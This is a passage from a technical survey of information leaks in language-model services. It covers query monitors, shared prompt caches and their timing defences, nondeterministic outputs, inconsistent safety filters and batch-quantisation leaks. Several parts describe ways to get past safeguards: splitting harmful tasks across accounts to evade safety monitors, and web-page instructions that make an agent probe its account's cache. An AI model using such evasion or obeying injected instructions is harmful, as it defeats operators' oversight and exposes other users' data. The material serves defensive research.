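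Blacklight treats repetition as a sign of an attack, but TwinGate allows a request it has allowed before, because many people send chatbots the same harmless requests. The CIFAR-10 result therefore doesn't carry over directly to TwinGate, although TwinGate's refusals can still depend on what other users have sent.

The TwinGate paper notes that storing requests indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles. Its monitor merged similar requests and discarded those that had gone longest without a match, and it stayed nearly as effective with a store a quarter the size of the total traffic. This reduces how much could leak, but the monitor still has to store some of what other people sent.

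Per-user monitoring protects other users' requests but misses coordinated accounts, which pooled monitoring can catch only by letting one person's requests affect another's answers. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), even pooled monitoring is not enough without a reliable way to link accounts to people, and stronger identity checks take away some of users' access and privacy.

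### How much a random threshold would help

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a monitor could wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they leave the idea to future work. It closely resembles the random threshold that Harnik and his co-authors proposed for cloud storage, so the same arithmetic applies.

If the monitor picked a threshold at random between 2 and 101 for each group of similar queries, an observer's first query would reveal one earlier submission 1% of the time, compared with every time under Blacklight, which always rejects the second copy. This would also help innocent users, because two people who happened to submit the same picture would rarely have a query rejected.

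The tradeoff here is in security rather than bandwidth, because the monitor answers more of an attacker's queries, about 50 on average in each group before the first rejection. That may be acceptable when an attack on an image classifier needs at least a thousand similar queries, but an attacker whose queries fell into several groups would get about 50 answered in each.

The protection also weakens if the monitor regularly deletes its records, because it must then draw new thresholds. If Bob submitted the same image every day for 30 days and an observer checked each day, the chance of at least one revealing rejection would be 26% instead of 1%.

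Requiring more related requests before refusing makes a monitor miss more harmful tasks when each task takes only a few requests. TwinGate caught 77% of harmful tasks when it required one related request in the store, 73% when it required two, and 51% when it required three. Choosing among these three settings at random for each task would catch about 67%. A single earlier request would still be enough to cause a refusal a third of the time, compared with 1% in the image example, so users would get far less protection. A threshold of 50 or 100 related requests would make the monitor useless against a task that takes five.

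### What providers have disclosed

Providers have described some of their monitoring. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days, partly to look for abuse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets and had split the work into tasks that looked innocent. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

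Refusing a live request because of something another person sent can stop an attack immediately, but an outsider sees the refusal. Combining sessions in an investigation instead may leave nothing for an outsider to observe, though the investigation may finish too late to stop the attack.

No published study appears to have measured how much a language model's query monitor reveals about other users' requests. The TwinGate paper and the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues instead measured how many attacks their monitors caught and how many harmless requests they refused. The perfect score against Blacklight is a poor guide to what a chatbot's monitor would reveal, because Blacklight had one simple reason to reject an image. A chatbot may refuse a request because of the model's training, a rule about that request alone, or a comparison with other people's requests. The refusal may not show which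 reason applied, but in *Exposing the Guardrails* (2025), Villa, Mirza and Pöpper found that an image-generation service's response times could indicate which safety filter acted.

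## 2024 to 2026: response times reveal the contents of shared prompt caches

A prefix cache can speed up one user's request because of what another user sent. Caches provide the best measured evidence of timing leaks between users of a model service, although they are not filters. Researchers have tested them on commercial services and in the laboratory.

### Why the first token arrives sooner

A prefix cache stores the model's results for each token in blocks. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, each block covers 16 tokens. Each block's label depends on its own tokens and on the label of the block before it, so a new request can reuse only the blocks that come before the first difference in its prompt. The model computes the rest. Two prompts that differ in their first word share no blocks, even if all the words after it are the same.

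Sun and Xiao divide the time to the first token into three parts. The gateway receives the request and sends it to a server, which here means one copy of the model with its own graphics processor. The request then waits in that server's queue. Execution is the time the model spends on the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 5,000 tokens, the model needs 0.1 milliseconds for each, and the cache already holds the first 4,000:

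| Part | Nothing cached | First 4,000 tokens cached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Queue | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Execution | 500 ms | 100 ms |
| Time to first token | 750 ms | 350 ms |

A request is a hit if its opening is already in the cache, and a miss otherwise. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the difference in response time between hits and misses grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster processors and nearly disappears on a busy server, where queueing time varies by far more than the time a hit saves. A hit can also change the queueing time, because many gateways preferentially send requests to a server that already holds the start of the prompt.

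Some services charge less for cached tokens, so they tell users how many tokens came from the cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's discount on its GPT-5 models was 90%. An observer who can read the cached-token count doesn't need to measure response times.

A cache hit on a text that the observer has never sent shows that somebody else sent a prompt with the same opening, usually within the past few minutes or hours. This is membership inference on the cache. An observer who knows how a prompt begins could also guess the rest one piece at a time, as in divide-and-conquer attacks on padding checks.

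But each guess puts the observer's own text in the cache, so a second request with the same text is fast whether or not anyone else sent it. The observer therefore usually gets only one useful measurement per guess until the service deletes the entry.

### The first demonstrations and the 2024 audit

In September 2024 Song and colleagues showed, on a system they controlled, that response times could reveal other users' prompts piece by piece. That November Zheng and colleagues described InputSnatch, which improved the choice of guesses. These experiments showed that the leak was possible but did not establish whether commercial services shared their caches between customers.

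Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They compared response times for prompts that should have been cached with those for new random prompts. If a service had no cache, or did not share it between accounts, both groups should have had the same distribution of times.

They used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

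D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_cached(t) − F_new(t)

F_cached(t) is the share of supposedly cached prompts answered within time t, and F_new(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second are answered within 400 milliseconds, an observer who calls every answer within that time a cache hit has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%, a gap of 0.5. D is therefore the advantage, or true-positive rate minus false-positive rate, of the best time limit on the measured data.

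The audit counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each group, D had to reach about 0.27. A threshold this strict can miss a real cache whose effect is small compared with network delays.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 services. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache across users. They also found from the timings that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, reused its cached results for the openings of earlier texts. This works only if the model's results for a token don't depend on the tokens after it, a design detail OpenAI had not published.

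They found evidence that users could learn about one another's requests, but they did not manage to extract anyone's prompt or show that somebody could read a stranger's conversation.

The researchers reported the leaks to the providers before publishing, and providers have since restricted sharing to a single account, though the exact boundary varies. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic separates them by workspace within an organisation. vLLM shares its cache across all requests by default but lets an operator add a salt, an extra value included in the label of the first block, so that requests with different salts can't match even if their text is identical.

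### When many people share an account

Separating caches by account seems to work when customers use a provider directly. Between November and December 2025, Fahey found no cache sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks, but did find it when requests went through OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many providers' models. By default, OpenRouter sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, so they all reach the provider under one account.

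| Provider | Separate accounts, used directly | Separate OpenRouter accounts, default | Separate OpenRouter accounts, own provider keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | None detected | 4.8% of requests hit | None detected |
| Groq | None detected | 100% of requests hit | None detected |
| Fireworks | None detected | Hits detected by timing | None detected |

The figures for OpenAI and Groq come from reported counts of cached tokens. At Groq, the timing test found no significant difference, even though the counts showed a cache hit every time. A service may therefore share its cache even if a timing test doesn't detect it.

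*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways that connect customers to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and all five let one customer's request hit another's cached text when the two shared a credential. The researchers also found hits between accounts on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested. Those 12 listings accounted for 33.7% of the eligible traffic.

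On one live route, they also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text from another account they controlled. The text contained 16 bits of information, equivalent to one choice among 65,536 possibilities. The recovery required precise counts of cached tokens, a stable route and a list of candidates that included the right answer, so it doesn't show that an attacker could recover an ordinary private prompt. A cache hit also doesn't identify the customer who sent the text.

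Services usually cache a prompt's opening only if it is fairly long, often at least 1,024 tokens. This minimum offers AI agents little protection, because their prompts typically start with public instructions and tool descriptions. An observer can copy this public part and guess only what follows. All 17 such openings that the researchers collected from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode were longer than 1,024 tokens.

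A reseller can't always isolate its customers by giving each one a separate workspace at the provider. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more than 100 customers must put some in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues recommend adding the customer's identity to the cache label after the prompt's public opening. In their model, customers could still share the cached public part, and costs rose by only 1.7–2.5%.

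Even when an account has one owner, some of its requests may need to stay hidden from whoever sends the others. An agent can send requests that nobody reviews, and hidden instructions on a web page might make it probe for what else the account has sent. Someone with a stolen credential could do the same. Sun and Xiao tested an observer inside the victim's account and found that account isolation leaked about as much as no protection.

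An operator could give every request its own salt, but the model would then have to process every prompt from the beginning. In one test, this cut the servers' throughput to 38% of normal.

### Protecting guesses after the first

Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which lets users share cached text until the sharing looks risky. Suppose User 1 and User 2 fill in the same form with different names. When User 2 reuses the form's opening, CacheSolidarity marks the point where their prompts diverge. User 3 can still reuse the cached opening but not either name, so a correct guess at a name takes as long as a wrong one.

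This protects the names only after a second user has reused the opening. If User 3 is the first to reuse it and guesses the right name on the first try, the whole prompt is a cache hit. CacheSolidarity also doesn't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to mark.

Pennas and colleagues argue that both cases are rare. They hid private details in four collections of real prompts and had a language model guess them. On average, 3.24% of prompts were recoverable on the first attempt. But this test measures how hard it is to guess an unknown detail. Someone who already has a document needs only one attempt to check whether a colleague has sent it to the service.

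CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separating users completely. It can also switch itself off when cache hits and misses take similar amounts of time, as judged by a threshold the operator sets. A badly chosen threshold could leave users unprotected while an observer can still tell hits from misses.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps using the cache but delays responses when someone appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. With the main settings, the first attempt gets a normal response, but a second attempt soon afterwards triggers delays that make cache hits look like misses. Mirage delays the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the first token would make the next few arrive in a burst.

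The delay is long enough to cover about 97% of recent cache misses. The user waits longer, but the server can work on other requests during the delay. Yan and Zhang report up to 1.6 times the throughput of defences that stop cache sharing. If the user makes no new guesses, the delays end after about 138 seconds.

The security argument depends on the secret being hard to guess. One free attempt at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but one at a diagnosis with ten equally likely values has a 1 in 10 chance. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so a person with several accounts would get several free attempts.

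### Isonomy: hiding every hit

Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's system, treats every request as private by default, even within an account. Requests can openly share cached text only if the customer puts them in the same group. The servers still reuse cached text from other groups, but Isonomy is designed to hide those cache hits, including the first.

Isonomy makes each hidden hit look like its "miss twin", the same request arriving at the same time but without access to other groups' cached text. In the earlier example, the hit is ready after 350 milliseconds and its twin would have been ready after 750, so Isonomy holds the response for about 400 milliseconds. It also reports the twin's count of cached tokens and charges the twin's price, because the real count or price could reveal the hit.

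Working out when the twin would have finished is difficult because nobody runs it. Isonomy first determines which server the twin would have joined, because the actual request may go to a different server that holds the cached text and has a different queue. In a test where a second server had just become available, estimating the twin's finish time from the wrong server gave an upper bound of 0.433 on an observer's advantage. Using the right server reduced the bound to 0.074, which was within the noise.

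Isonomy then estimates the finishing time in one of two ways. In prediction mode, it reconstructs the twin's place in the queue and adds up the expected durations of the steps before its first token. This mode is predictive mitigation with a separate prediction for each request.

A real miss sometimes finishes later than predicted, and Isonomy can't release a response before it is ready. It therefore sets a random release time slightly after the predicted time, late enough to cover most misses. If its estimates are right and the hit is ready early enough, this limits the observer's advantage to 0.01. In tests on ordinary traffic, hits waited 340 milliseconds on average and misses waited 19.

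In execution mode, Isonomy reserves a place in the queue for the work that the cache made unnecessary. The server fills that place with other requests if any fit, and with dummy work otherwise. It sends the response when that work finishes. This mode relies less on predictions but wastes much more computing time.

To test Isonomy, Sun and Xiao had one account send either a chosen text or a different one, with equal probability. They then sent the chosen text from a second account and used the response time to guess which text the first had sent. An observer with advantage ε guesses correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2.

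| System | Advantage, 7,168 shared tokens | Advantage, 16,384 shared tokens | Chance of a correct guess, 16,384 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected, two servers | 0.210 | 0.980 | 99.0% |
| Unprotected, eight servers | 0.170 | 0.929 | 96.5% |
| Prediction mode, two servers | 0.000 | −0.016 | 49.2% |
| Prediction mode, eight servers | −0.006 | 0.068 | 53.4% |
| Execution mode, eight servers | −0.006 | −0.020 | 49.0% |

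The small negative values are noise. The highest estimate for either mode was 0.068, compared with up to 0.980 without protection. That estimate came from only about 230 trials of each kind, and its 95% upper bound was 0.175, at which the observer would guess correctly 59% of the time. The results for 7,168 tokens are much more precise. For 2,048 tokens, the observer's time limit didn't work even without protection, so that comparison provides little evidence about the defence.

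These probabilities assume that a hit and a miss are equally likely beforehand. When few of the candidate texts are cached, a much smaller share of the observer's positive results are correct.

Sun and Xiao also tested the other two defences, using 7,168 shared tokens and two servers. For an observer's first guess, the upper bound was 0.262 with CacheSolidarity and 0.257 with Mirage, close to the 0.302 measured without protection. For later guesses, it fell to 0.052 and 0.029 respectively. Isonomy's bound was about 0.02. Sun and Xiao developed a competing system, and they simulated Mirage's delays and chose some of its settings. But the designers of CacheSolidarity and Mirage also acknowledge the weakness on first guesses.

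Isonomy's performance depends heavily on the mode. The next table shows throughput on two servers as a fraction of their throughput with unprotected sharing.

| System | Mostly continuing conversations | Many documents shared across accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Account isolation | 0.945 | 0.802 |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.480 | 0.518 |
| No reuse at all | 0.381 | 0.434 |

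Prediction mode does better than account isolation because it can reuse text from every account. The advantage is small when people mostly continue their own conversations and much larger when different accounts ask about the same documents. Prediction mode added as much as a quarter of a second to the time within which 90% of requests received their first token.

| Defence | What it hides | What it assumes | Main cost |
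| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CacheSolidarity | Text that follows an opening two users have shared | The observer's first guess is usually wrong | Some lost reuse |
| Mirage | Hits after a user's first guess | Secrets are hard to guess, and few people have many accounts | Delays after repeated guesses |
| Isonomy | Every hit outside a request's own group | Users can't detect one another's workload | Hidden hits are no faster or cheaper for the user |

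The last drawback may be unavoidable. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) proves that if users can't detect other accounts' cached text at all, they can't benefit from it either, because any discount or faster answer would reveal that the text was cached. The provider keeps the savings, as a storage company does when it removes duplicate files only after customers have uploaded them.

### Whether one request can detect another's workload

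*Where the Savings Go* also describes a leak that remains when the server delays its response to a cache hit. When a server skips processing the cached part of one prompt, it can start the next request sooner. In laboratory deployments, the shorter response times of requests queued behind a hit revealed it, even though those requests contained none of the cached text.

Isonomy doesn't hide this effect, so it is suitable only for services where customers can't detect one another's workload. Sun and Xiao designed a test that doesn't need a shared cache. In each trial, they sent one request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token prompt, chosen at random. They sent short requests at almost the same time and checked whether the response times of those short requests revealed which prompt the first request carried.

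The long prompt added more work than the cache hits under study would save. If that extra work can't be detected in other requests' response times, a hit should be even harder to detect there. The long request's own response time served as a control, to check that the test could detect the long prompt at all.

They tested small models from three providers: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

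| Service | Advantage from the request's own time | Advantage from another request's time | 95% upper bound for another request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

An observer could usually detect the long prompt from the request's own response time, but learned nothing measurable from another request's time. Sun and Xiao apply this to caches by comparing both a hit and a miss with sending no request. If an observer can distinguish each from no request with an advantage of at most 0.037, the advantage in distinguishing a hit from a miss is at most twice that, or 0.074, which means guessing correctly at most 53.7% of the time.

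The doubling assumes that the long prompt follows the same route through the service as the hit would. A gateway may send prompts with the same opening to the same server, so the researchers ran another test in which all requests shared an opening of their own. They again found no effect beyond noise, but they ran fewer trials. For OpenAI, the upper bound was 0.138 before they adjusted for changes in load over time and 0.129 afterwards. Doubling the larger figure gives 0.276, or a correct guess 64% of the time, so this test rules out much less than the earlier one.

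The results cover the models, routes and response times that Sun and Xiao tested, and each bound applies to an observer who watches one other request. An observer might learn more by combining many responses more effectively or choosing quieter moments, and a provider could change how it distributes requests. On these large services, two requests may rarely have reached the same server. A company that runs its own model on one server sends every request through the same queue, so it would have to run the test itself before relying on Isonomy, or keep a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another.

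## Why language-model pipelines do not behave like cryptographic code

To hide a cache hit, Isonomy has to estimate when the request would have finished if it had run. The designer of an AES chip does not have this problem, because the chip takes the same steps every time. Constant-time code and Kocher's attacks both depend on this regularity. The attacks also depended on an unchanging key and on being able to test a guess at part of that key.

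| | Cipher on a chip | Language-model service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | The same for every message | Depend on the request, the answer and other users |
| Repeating an input | Same result, slightly different timing | Text, verdict and timing can all change |
| The secret | One key, often 128 bits | Many records, requests and rules, which change |
| Hiding the leak | Leaves the result as it was | Can delay every answer or defeat the component's purpose |

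### Steps that depend on the answer

A model service determines many of its steps while it runs. The length of an answer isn't known until the model generates the last token, and because the model usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. A gateway also chooses a server for each request. In Sun and Xiao's tests on eight servers, 78% of the cached tokens that a request could reuse were on a different server from the one the request would otherwise have joined. With two servers, the share was about 35%.

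Checking the answer adds more branches. In the moderation study by Hu and colleagues, the filter flagged 9.6% of the answers in 1,250 test conversations, which contained far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. After a second model rewrote each flagged answer once, the filter blocked 0.24% of all answers.

The design the researchers chose took 0.47 seconds on average to produce a rewrite, while designs that used GPT-5 took more than 17. The time also varied within a single design. In a second test on public data, half the rewrites took less than half a second, but a tenth took more than 3.9 seconds. Rewriting also changed the length of the answer. Of the 109 rewrites the researchers read, 72 were refusals, and these cut the average answer from 326 words to 61.

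Hu and colleagues took these measurements to compare designs, not to look for leaks, but the structure is the same as in square-and-multiply, where the computer performs an extra multiplication only if a hidden bit is 1. An observer could notice a 17-second rewrite without Kocher's careful predictions. Explaining the delay would be harder, since a long queue or a long answer can cause the same delay.

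### The same request, a different answer

A chip that decrypts the same message twice with the same key gets the same result, but a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the user sets the temperature (how randomly the service picks tokens) to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 80 different answers from one model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

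The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 makes no difference. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling together, so the number of other users can slightly change a token's probability. Occasionally this changes which token is most likely, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

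Software that always adds in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another open-source program for running models. The slowdown can affect everyone who shares the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of the eleven needed repeatable output.

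*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses padding, much as a cryptographer might. When generating tokens, the system always computes a full batch and fills any empty places with dummy work. It processes prompts one at a time, because their lengths vary by orders of magnitude and padding them all to one length would waste too much computation. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with fixed-order software and 32.6 with CoRun. Zhao and colleagues prove that a request gets the same tokens whoever else is using the server, if the hardware and software stay the same, but their proof doesn't cover response times.

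A prefix cache can also change a model's output. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers ran 80 multi-step tasks one request at a time, so the batch size never varied. Without a cache, repeated runs matched in every token. Reusing the cache changed one model's output in 37.4% of the tasks, or 82.5% when the researchers compressed its weights from 16 bits to about four. When they restored the cache to the same state each time, the outputs repeated exactly.

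The variation that a user would mistake for noise therefore came from what the server had processed earlier. Cryptographers can average noise away because it is unrelated to the secret, but here the secret may partly cause the variation. Sun and Xiao include such differences in the text in their list of what Isonomy is not designed to hide.

### Filters that change their verdicts

Filters can also be inconsistent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested models from six providers on a guessing game. A filter run by Moonshot blocked ten identical requests in a row, although two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed. Three of the six providers also gave users no control over temperature.

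If Moonshot's filter had decided each request independently with the same odds, the two requests that passed would have been the first two of the twelve only once in 66 cases. This suggests that something about the service changed between requests, though twelve requests are too few to be sure. Repeating a request helps average out random errors, but it doesn't correct for a change like that.

The model's own refusals also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on a small Llama model under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The decision to refuse or comply changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Some of this variation came from the program that classified the answers, since the figure was 27.3% with a different classifier.

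A model that acts as a filter can also change its verdict when the operator rewords its rules. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four such models with rewritten policies that kept the same meaning. One model gave the same verdict on a clear case four times, then reversed it when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. On clear cases, the effect was 2.7–3.7% for three of the models. For the fourth, a Gemini model, it was 6.5% or 21.5%, depending on how one counts replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. When an outsider sees a verdict change, the cause may therefore be an edit to the operator's instructions rather than anything about another user.

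### Effects between requests in a batch

The number of requests in a batch can change an answer through rounding. In some models, the contents of one request can also affect the answer to another through dynamic quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each number inside the model to one of 256 levels. The server chooses the levels to fit the largest and smallest numbers in the batch.

Suppose the numbers in Alice's request run from 0 to 5.1. The levels are then 0.02 apart, and the server can store 1.26 exactly. If Bob's request is in the same batch, shares her levels, and contains a 51, the levels have to be 0.2 apart. The server then rounds her 1.26 to 1.2, so her result depends on his request.

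*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such effects in 1,680 model files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, proved that 361 files kept the requests in a batch separate and found that 269 did not, because of dynamic quantisation. Their analysis was inconclusive for the other 1,050. They describe the leak as "potentially difficult to exploit", and the finding concerns how the files work, not any theft of data.

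In *Quantamination* (2026), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues surveyed the software that runs models. One mode of vLLM and tools from ONNX Runtime and PyTorch shared levels across a batch by default, and SGLang offered this as an option. In experiments with two requests in a batch, the researchers recovered the other request's tokens with at least 99.6% accuracy. They acknowledge that differences in hardware and software make this harder on a real service. Choosing separate levels for each token removes the leak, and many services already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster.

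The cryptographic approach works well in this case. Küchler and colleagues tested for non-interference, meaning that each user's output depends only on that user's input. They could prove it because a model file, unlike the surrounding service, lists its operations in advance. With respect to other users' requests, non-interference is equivalent to differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Each proof covers one set of input sizes and leaves out timing, so a server running a model that passes can still leak information through its cache or queue.

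### A large and changing secret

An attacker can use power traces to test guesses for each byte of an AES key separately, but most components around a language model don't reveal whether a guess is partly correct. Deduplication compares whole records or large parts of them, and a safety filter classifies a passage by its meaning. The main exception is a filter that blocks exact copies of short sequences, which Debenedetti and colleagues exploited to recover login keys in their simulation. A prefix cache also reveals whether the start of a guess is correct, but only one whole block at a time.

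The secrets also change over time. OpenAI unblocked the name "David Mayer" within days of the news about it, and GitHub refreshes its index of public code every few months. Measurements taken in different weeks may therefore be of different secrets. Some systems were protected from Kocher's timing attack in a similar way, because they used a new exponent for every calculation.

In another respect, a model service is more exposed, because the secrets it holds can be as small as one bit. If a 128-bit AES key leaks one bit, the attacker still has 2^127 keys to try. But whether a patient's record was in a collection about one disease is a yes-or-no fact, so a one-bit leak can reveal all of it. Cryptographers can tolerate small leaks if the key is long enough, but holding records about a million people doesn't give a developer that margin for any one of them.

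### Sixty seconds for a two-second answer

Constant-time AES is practical because every block takes the same amount of work to encrypt. Suppose a model service answers a typical question in two seconds and its longest permitted answer takes sixty. To make every response take the same time, the service would have to hold the two-second answer for 58 more seconds. It would also have to stop streaming, or stream every answer at the same pace for a full minute.

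The delay uses little computing power, because the processor can work on something else while a finished answer waits. At 100 requests a second, though, the service would have 6,000 requests open at any moment instead of 200. If it also had to hide the work from somebody measuring its power use, it would need to run dummy computation for the remaining 58 seconds of a typical request, which would make the total computation 30 times as large.

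A compromise is to release answers only after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds. Users would wait at most twice as long as necessary for any answer that takes more than a second. With six possible release times, each response time would reveal at most 2.6 bits, but that can still expose a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the answer was rewritten. An answer that is ready after 1.8 seconds is released at two seconds, but a half-second rewrite would delay its release to four.

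The service could hide just the rewriting step by delaying the answers that don't need it. In Hu and colleagues' main test, rewriting added only 0.045 seconds per request on average, because most answers weren't rewritten. Hiding the step would mean holding every answer for about half a second, and longer to hide the slowest rewrites too. In their public test, a delay of 3.9 seconds would still have exposed a tenth of the rewrites.

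Sun and Xiao reject a common release time because it would delay everyone. Isonomy instead hides only whether a request hit the cache and leaves the rest of its timing unchanged.

### Decisions that users have to see

Equalizing response times can't hide a decision that the service has to tell the user about. When Moonshot's filter acts, the user gets an error message stating that the service rejected the request as high risk. That message would reveal the filter's decision even if it always arrived after exactly two seconds.

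TLS could use one error for both bad padding and a bad authentication code because the receiver discards the message in either case, and an honest user never needs to know which check failed. Adding a delay can't make a filter's two outcomes look the same, because the user gets an answer in only one of them.

A service can still hide the reason by using the same message for every kind of refusal, but this also hides the reason from honest users. Moonshot's error didn't identify which part of the prompt was responsible, so a few paragraphs made a prompt of about 126,000 tokens unusable.

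Silent rewriting gives the user an ordinary-looking answer instead of a block. It works best when the user doesn't know what the original would have contained. It can also remove useful information. Hu and colleagues found that some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm left out where to get help.

### How far averaging helps an observer

Cryptographic code also runs on irregular machines. Processors change speed, other programs compete for the cache, and networks delay packets, yet Brumley and Boneh extracted a server's key over a network. Random variation usually only increases the number of measurements an attacker needs, so the irregularity of a model service might seem to offer little protection.

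This objection is largely right about inconsistent verdicts. If a filter gives its usual verdict 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven attempts matches the usual verdict about 99% of the time. Most of the prompts in *The Instability of Safety* got more consistent decisions than that. The decision never changed for 68% of them and changed only occasionally for another 17.7%.

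Averaging removes noise only if an observer can measure the same secret repeatedly. Sun and Xiao found that a cache hit on 2,048 tokens typically saved 20 to 40 milliseconds, while requests waited in the queue for seconds. If the waiting time has a standard deviation of one second, an observer needs about 10,000 measurements to make a 30-millisecond saving three times as large as the remaining noise. But the first measurement puts the observer's own text in the cache, so the other 9,999 can't show whether it was there before. A hit on 16,384 tokens saved so much time that one measurement was usually enough. An operator can therefore rely on the noise to hide only small effects that an observer can't measure again.

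### What each measure of leakage can certify

A statistical test such as Welch's t-test can certify that an observable depends on the thing the tester varied. It doesn't show how much an observer could learn. Here are two imaginary services, with normally distributed response times:

| Service | Effect of the secret, as a share of the noise | Timings in each group | Average t | Advantage from one timing |
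| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 7.1 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.38 |

Service A normally fails the test at the usual threshold of 4.5, and service B normally passes. But someone with a single timing measurement learns almost nothing from A and guesses correctly 69% of the time with B. A's leak matters for a key that an attacker can measure a million times, but B's is far worse for a cache entry that an observer can test only once.

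A live service is also harder to test than a chip. If a tester sends one group of requests in the morning and the other at night, the test may detect the difference in load. Choosing the group at random before each request avoids this. In both fields, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Hu and colleagues make this point about their own results, in which blocking and rewriting let through the same number of harmful answers. To claim that the two are equivalent, they would have had to choose a margin in advance and show that any difference was smaller.

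Advantage is a better measure for a single yes-or-no question, because it shows how much one observation helps to answer it. But a measured advantage applies only to the observer tested, and someone with a better method might do better. A proof can cover every method, though Isonomy's limit of 0.01 holds only if its predictions are accurate.

Small advantages can also add up. If 50 observations don't affect one another's timing, the proof limits their combined advantage to 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. The actual advantage depends on the kind of leak. If each observation has an independent 1% chance of exposing Bob completely and otherwise reveals nothing, the chance that at least one of the 50 exposes him is 39%.

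Differential privacy gives the broadest guarantee because it covers every observer and every record. A developer can also add up the ε values of repeated uses to bound the total privacy loss. But it requires a component whose output is partly random and depends only slightly on any one record. An exact-match filter can't meet this requirement, and neither can a monitor that refuses a request only because another user sent the same one.

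The guarantee also covers only the results included in its definition. If a developer trains a model with ε = 1 but preparing the data takes an hour longer whenever Bob's record is present, the proof still holds for the finished model. However, anyone who can time the preparation can tell that Bob's record was there.
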